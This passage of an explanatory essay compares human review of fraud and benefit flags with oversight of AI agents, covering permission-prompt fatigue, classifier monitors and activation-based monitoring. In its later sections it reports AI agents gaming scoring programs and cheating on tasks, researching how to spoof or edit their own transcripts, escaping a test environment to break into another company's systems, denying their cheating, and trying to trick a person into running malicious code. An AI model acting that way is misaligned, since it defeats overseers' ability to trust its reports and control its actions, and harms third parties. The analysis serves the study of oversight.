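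Reviewers who form a view before seeing the score can also lose the benefit of a correct score. The Douglas County teams worked this way and rarely changed their view afterward, so they gained little from the tool. Hiding the score also doesn't hide the flag, because the reviewer knows the case arrived for a reason. An office can weaken that hint by mixing in randomly chosen cases, as the DWP does.

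Forms like the Home Office's make rejecting a flag more work than accepting it, and requiring reasons for both decisions would remove that difference. Green lists written reasons for overrides among the practices that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate, and there is even less evidence about requiring reasons for agreement. If staff confirm 950 flags a week and spend two minutes justifying each, they would need about 32 extra hours. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would take about three hours. If those cases were chosen after the decision, reviewers would still have an incentive to read every file, because they wouldn't know which ones they would have to justify.

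Explanations are popular with policymakers, but the studies described under automation bias found little benefit from them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the biased AI even though they were given explanations. Green cites research in which people trusted advice more because of explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a particular payment.

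Training helps somewhat if it includes the software's mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some people experience failures of an automated aid while they learned to run a simulated life-support system. Those people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. Telling people to verify the output helps less. Green notes that automation bias persists after training and instructions. This evidence, too, comes mainly from simulators.

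### Adding people

Adding a second reader is one of the few remedies supported by evidence from everyday work. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Taylor and Potts pooled studies of this practice in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008). When a further opinion settled disagreements, two readers found slightly more cancers and called back slightly fewer healthy women than one reader did. However, reading scans differs from checking fraud flags, and the radiologists in those studies weren't reviewing cases flagged by a machine.

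The invented bank could limit the extra work by using a second reader only when the first wants to block a payment. That happens 2,853 times, for 855 frauds and 1,998 honest payments. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the bank will block about 812 frauds and 400 honest payments, so 67% of its blocks will be right instead of 30%. But two analysts will often misjudge the same payments. If the second reader clears only half of the honest payments, 45% of the blocks will be right. In both cases, the second reader lets through about 43 frauds that the first would have blocked. The second reader should not see the first one's answer, or both may become less careful.

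There is less evidence for team review, and the Colorado trial found no clear sign that larger teams kept children safer. Team review also takes much more staff time, so it suits a few serious cases a day better than thousands of payments.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Planted cases can improve reviews as well as measure them. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues, who showed that people overlook rare targets, tested several ways to prevent this. Most failed, but after a short session with many targets and immediate feedback, participants missed fewer rare targets for a while. This was a laboratory search task. A bank could copy the method by starting each shift with a few solved cases, half of them fraud, and immediately telling analysts which they got wrong.

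There is little direct evidence that limiting reviewers' workload helps. Ancker and colleagues found that a heavy workload did not by itself make primary care clinicians ignore alerts. A limit also can't help unless the organisation decides what to do with the flags that exceed it. At the medium threshold, the invented bank needs about 1,815 hours to give each flag ten minutes. If it has only 900, it must hire people, raise the threshold, or leave about half of the flagged customers waiting, which replaces harm from careless decisions with harm from delay.

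Reviewers may also lose interest because they never learn whether their work matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors soon found the work repetitive, and most said they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

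After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, save some for later, discuss them with other tutors, write to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' earlier criticisms. Tutors liked choosing their cases and sharing them with colleagues, and nearly all gave higher ratings for how competent they felt. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't fix this unless reviewers' corrections regularly change the system.

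This study offers rare evidence from people's everyday jobs, but it covers only eight tutors and has no comparison group. The tutors reviewed conversations after they happened, so they couldn't prevent a mistake from reaching a student. The researchers measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the AI's errors the tutors caught.

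## What flag review implies for overseeing more capable AI

Companies now sell AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own. An agent can spend hours searching files, writing and running code, and sending messages. The usual safeguard is a person who approves the agent's actions or reviews the ones that monitoring software flags. Banks and benefit offices use much the same arrangement, so their reviewers' experience is also evidence about overseeing agents.

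The argument from flag review to capable AI has three premises:

1. People who review flags fail in known ways. They accept wrong flags, ignore correct ones and approve cases they haven't examined.
2. More capable systems make the reviewer's job harder. They produce more output, their errors are fewer and subtler, they give persuasive reasons for what they did, and some of their work is beyond the reviewer's own ability.
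3. The available remedies don't make up for this.

If all three premises hold, human approval alone is a weak safeguard for capable AI. It doesn't follow that a person adds nothing, or that a person combined with other safeguards would fail. Only the second premise is mainly about the future, and researchers can partly test it today because programmers already supervise agents every working day.

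### Approving an agent's commands

The best data come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its agent for programmers, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. A permission prompt isn't quite a flag, because harmless commands trigger it too, as if a bank set its threshold so low that nearly every payment went to an analyst. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

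Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate has more than halved, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the agent now proposes fewer bad commands or users look less closely.

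Anthropic therefore used planted cases. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

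The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much like the clinicians who accepted fewer drug alerts as they received more of them. (Unless the vendor chose the moment at random, part of the drop may reflect differences between people who work fast and people who work slowly.)

Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most users, starting with Claude Code in August 2026. Anthropic has a commercial reason to like this result, because users who aren't interrupted get more out of the product. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same test. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees at least one block in about 10% of sessions. This suggests the classifier is far from blocking everything, but doesn't show how many of the blocks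 were right.

### Do programmers do better than clerks?

One objection to the first premise is that reviewers sometimes succeed, as the evidence from child welfare screening suggests. The failures described earlier mostly happened in offices that gave reviewers too little time, information or authority. By contrast, a programmer who supervises an agent usually understands the work, can stop the agent at any moment, and will suffer if it deletes the wrong files.

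The planted test removed that last advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Programmers may well notice more than 13.6% of dangerous commands when working on their own code. Anthropic's data from real use suggest otherwise. Among sessions that its safety software had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier approved actions. This evidence is weak because users chose their own approval mode and an AI model graded the harm.

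Programmers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is a better sign of what they can do. Many of those rejections are presumably requests for a different approach and have nothing to do with danger, but they show that people read the plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user is already thinking about what they want, while a permission prompt may be the eightieth of the day. The first premise therefore looks strong for frequent small approvals and much weaker for occasional large ones.

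Many users had also stopped reviewing before Anthropic changed the default. By the company's count, 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Someone using an agent can often turn off review entirely, while a bank analyst can skim the queue but not get rid of it. A rule that "a human approves every action" may therefore describe very little of what happens.

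### How developers supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025 to find out what people do instead of approving each step an agent takes. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, agreed on a plan with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning while it was working. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

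The interviews give some support to each part of the second premise. Volume is a problem because developers have to reread the code every time the agent fixes something, in case it changed anything else. One developer who did a lot of prototyping found that even changing a font size took a long time, because they hadn't written the code and barely understood it.

Several developers also treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done, which saved them from reading the code. But one of them estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and said that it sounded very confident when it was wrong. A reviewer who checks the plan against the agent's summary is comparing two documents that the agent wrote.

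Developers mostly trusted the agent with work that was unfamiliar to them. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they all "looked legit". That developer had time, authority and all the documents, but lacked the competence to judge the code.

As a shortcut, developers often ran tests on the agent's code and treated a pass as proof that the code was right. This is unsafe if the agent wrote the tests and nobody checked them. But one developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could stop reading the code. This looks like a better way to work, because people would be making a judgement they are able to make. Checking whether a test captures what a customer wants is often easier than checking thousands of lines of code. They would still miss any problem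 the tests don't cover, such as a security hole nobody thought of.

Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors got past these developers. Agents have also improved greatly since mid-2025. The developers were giving them fairly small tasks, which made it easier to go without live monitoring. Longer tasks would presumably make review harder, but these interviews can't show by how much.

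### Fewer mistakes, and what that does to the flags

The strongest objection to the second premise is that a better system does less that needs to be caught. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

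At those rates, Astra would cheat 80 times in 10,000 runs without review. Flash would cheat 6,280 times, and a reviewer who caught 90% of those cases would still miss 628, so an agent that rarely cheats can be safer without review than one that cheats often and is reviewed well.

This reply assumes that people keep giving agents the same tasks. Companies generally give an agent longer jobs and more access once they trust it, so each remaining mistake may do more harm. If the better agent's mistakes are each ten times as harmful, its 80 unsupervised cheats do more damage than the 628 that got past the other agent's reviewer.

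Rarer cheating also changes what the reviewer sees. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Both rates are invented, and the Gray Swan figures come from test scenarios, not ordinary use. The last row shows a hypothetical agent that cheats a tenth as often as Astra.

| Agent | Runs with cheating, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Cheats missed |
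|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 6,280 | 5,652 | 74 | 99% | 628 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 800 | 720 | 184 | 80% | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 80 | 72 | 198 | 27% | 8 |
| Imagined agent (0.08%) | 8 | 7 | 200 | 3% | 1 |

For Astra, the best agent, the monitor raises about 270 flags, of which 72 are right. That 27% precision is better than the invented bank's 8%, and the reviewer has far fewer flags to read than the 5,726 that Flash would produce. But nearly three in four of Astra's flags are wrong. With the imagined agent, almost all the flags are wrong, and reviewers who seldom find anything tend to stop looking.

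The table shows that a more capable agent leads to slightly more wrong flags, because the monitor has more honest runs to misjudge. A better monitor would reduce them. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest runs, Astra's runs would produce about 10 wrong flags and precision would rise to 88%. The outcome therefore depends on whether monitors improve faster than the agents' errors become rare, and on whether the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the earlier ones.

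The calculation counts a whole run as one case. Wrong flags are harder to avoid when a monitor judges each action separately. If it wrongly flagged 2% of actions at random and an agent took 100 actions in a run, about 87% of honest runs would contain at least one wrong flag.

A person still has to read the runs the monitor flags. If that reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, as the bank's analyst did, about 63% of the confirmed flags will be right. If the work is too difficult for the reviewer and they confirm half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, that share stays at 27%, and half of the detected cheating goes through. This is the problem described in the second premise, and giving the reviewer more time wouldn't change it.

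The base rate of cheating is hard to estimate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs when the instructions did not forbid it. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the records from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. The two figures have different denominators, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The measured rate also depends on the task, what counts as cheating and how carefully auditors look for it.

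### An AI reviewer before the human

The third premise is that remedies won't make up for the harder conditions. Some remedies used on human reviewers do carry over. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases work for agents, and a company can generate them cheaply. A second human reader helps less, because two people who can't follow a proof or a large change to a program won't follow it any better together.

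AI can do part of the reviewing. This remedy is new, but it is the most promising one and the main reason to doubt the premise. A Nebraska bank already uses AI agents to research alerts before an analyst decides, and the same method works for flags on agents. A first monitor, which has to be cheap because it checks every run, flags the suspicious ones. A second, more expensive model reads each flagged run in full, closes the flags that are plainly wrong, and passes the rest to a person with a summary of the evidence.

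Suppose that this second model closes 90% of the wrong flags on Astra's runs and mistakenly closes 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer now gets about 85 flags instead of 270, and 77% of them are right. At half an hour each, they take about 42 hours to review, down from 135. However, seven more cheats are missed, which brings the total to 15. The second model is still worth using if the reviewer would have dismissed more than about one correct flag in ten out of boredom and no longer does so with the shorter queue.

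An AI reviewer has other advantages over a human one. Its performance needn't decline during the day. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Developers can also improve it and then test it on examples it hasn't seen. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, wrote attacks meant to get dangerous actions past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were much more malicious than an agent's normal actions, so the 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

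### Errors that reviewers share

A second monitor, like a second human reader, adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two models trained on similar text by similar methods could easily miss the same cases, and two copies of one model almost certainly will.

Anthropic's test allows a rough check of whether people and the classifier make the same mistakes. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked six of those 116, but would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Counting a command as caught when either the classifier or the testers blocked it raises the detection rate only from 89.0%, the classifier's own rate, to 89.6%.

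In actual use, even those six would be lost, because a person who reviews only what the classifier flags never sees the commands it allows.

Agreement between machines can also mislead people. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. That is sensible if the agents err independently, but the developer couldn't tell whether they did. The same problem arises when an AI reviewer passes a flag on to a person. Two systems have now flagged the case, and the flag comes with a written argument against the agent, so a person who accepted wrong scores from one machine may accept this flag even more readily.

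AI help is a good reply to the claim that capable systems can't be overseen at all. It does less to refute the argument's own conclusion that human approval *alone* is weak. If the oversight works because a second model closes most of the flags and a classifier blocks most of the dangerous commands, then much of the protection comes from those models and depends on their error rates.

### Reading a model's internal activity

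An overseer of agents often lacks a second source, like the HMRC staff who had only travel records, because most of the evidence about what an agent was doing is text that the agent produced. Many monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this may become less useful because more of models' thinking happens outside the text as they improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

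One response is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to do this. The first describes a set of activations in ordinary English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which are possible only if the description captures much of the information in the activations.

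The researchers used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model thought it was being tested but didn't write that down, so a reader of the transcript couldn't have known. Other methods supported the finding. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that cheating is accompanied by a clear internal signal that simple detectors can pick up while the agent is running.

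Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is justified because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a description can be fluent and partly wrong. Both translating models also start as copies of the model they describe, so they may share errors. And the reviewer receives another plausible machine-written text, which people are bad at doubting. Still, if the descriptions are accurate often enough, they give the reviewer information that no amount of extra time with the transcript would provide.

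### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a benefit claim, an AI agent may try to change its own file. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes from the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents had done extensive research on how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts" because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

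Criminals hide from banks too, so the difference is one of degree. But a launderer doesn't usually write the bank's records, while an agent often writes most of the evidence about itself. It may also try to influence the person in charge. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In a later test by the same institute, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its model in that incident had deliberately been run without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the behaviour may be much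 rarer in products.

A monitor's detection rate may fall over time, even without any deception. When Kouremetis added stern warnings to the instructions, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A monitor that looked mainly for web searches would have overstated the improvement. The 90% detection rate in the worked example is realistic only if somebody keeps measuring it against the ways agents currently cheat.

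AI agents can also act much faster than people can review them. A bank can hold a payment while someone phones the customer, but an agent can run hundreds of commands in the time it takes a reviewer to open a file. An organisation can make the agent wait for approval, which brings back the permission prompts that people approve without reading, or it can let the agent continue and review the work later. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that later review can still be in time. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. If the company's own estimate is right, the failure was that nobody had switched on the monitor, and a human reviewer would have had time to act.

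Review afterwards also relies on somebody being able to undo the damage. HMRC could restore child benefit, but claimants had still gone weeks without it. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free some disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. It rates 3.4% of them as irreversible or critical harm, and almost 80% as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model rated them, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. But they do suggest that only a small minority of actions need review beforehand. A person who has to approve only those might read them as carefully as programmers read plans. Anthropic similarly recommends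 that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Rejecting a bad action may not stop other agents from copying it. When a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, other customers don't see how the fraudster attempted it, but AI agents that work together often share a record of what each has tried. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which found that seeing a teammate's cheat was enough to spread it. Among agents that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had already rejected, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer in such a system has to remove the cheat from the record as well as reject it.

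Some of the differences make oversight easier. A wrong flag on an agent usually just delays its user, while one on a family can stop the money it lives on. A company can therefore pause agents on much weaker suspicion than would justify suspending a benefit, if it has enough reviewers, human or AI, to clear the queue. It can also return the agent to the point just before the suspicious step and rerun it many times to see whether it does the same thing when the chance to cheat is gone.
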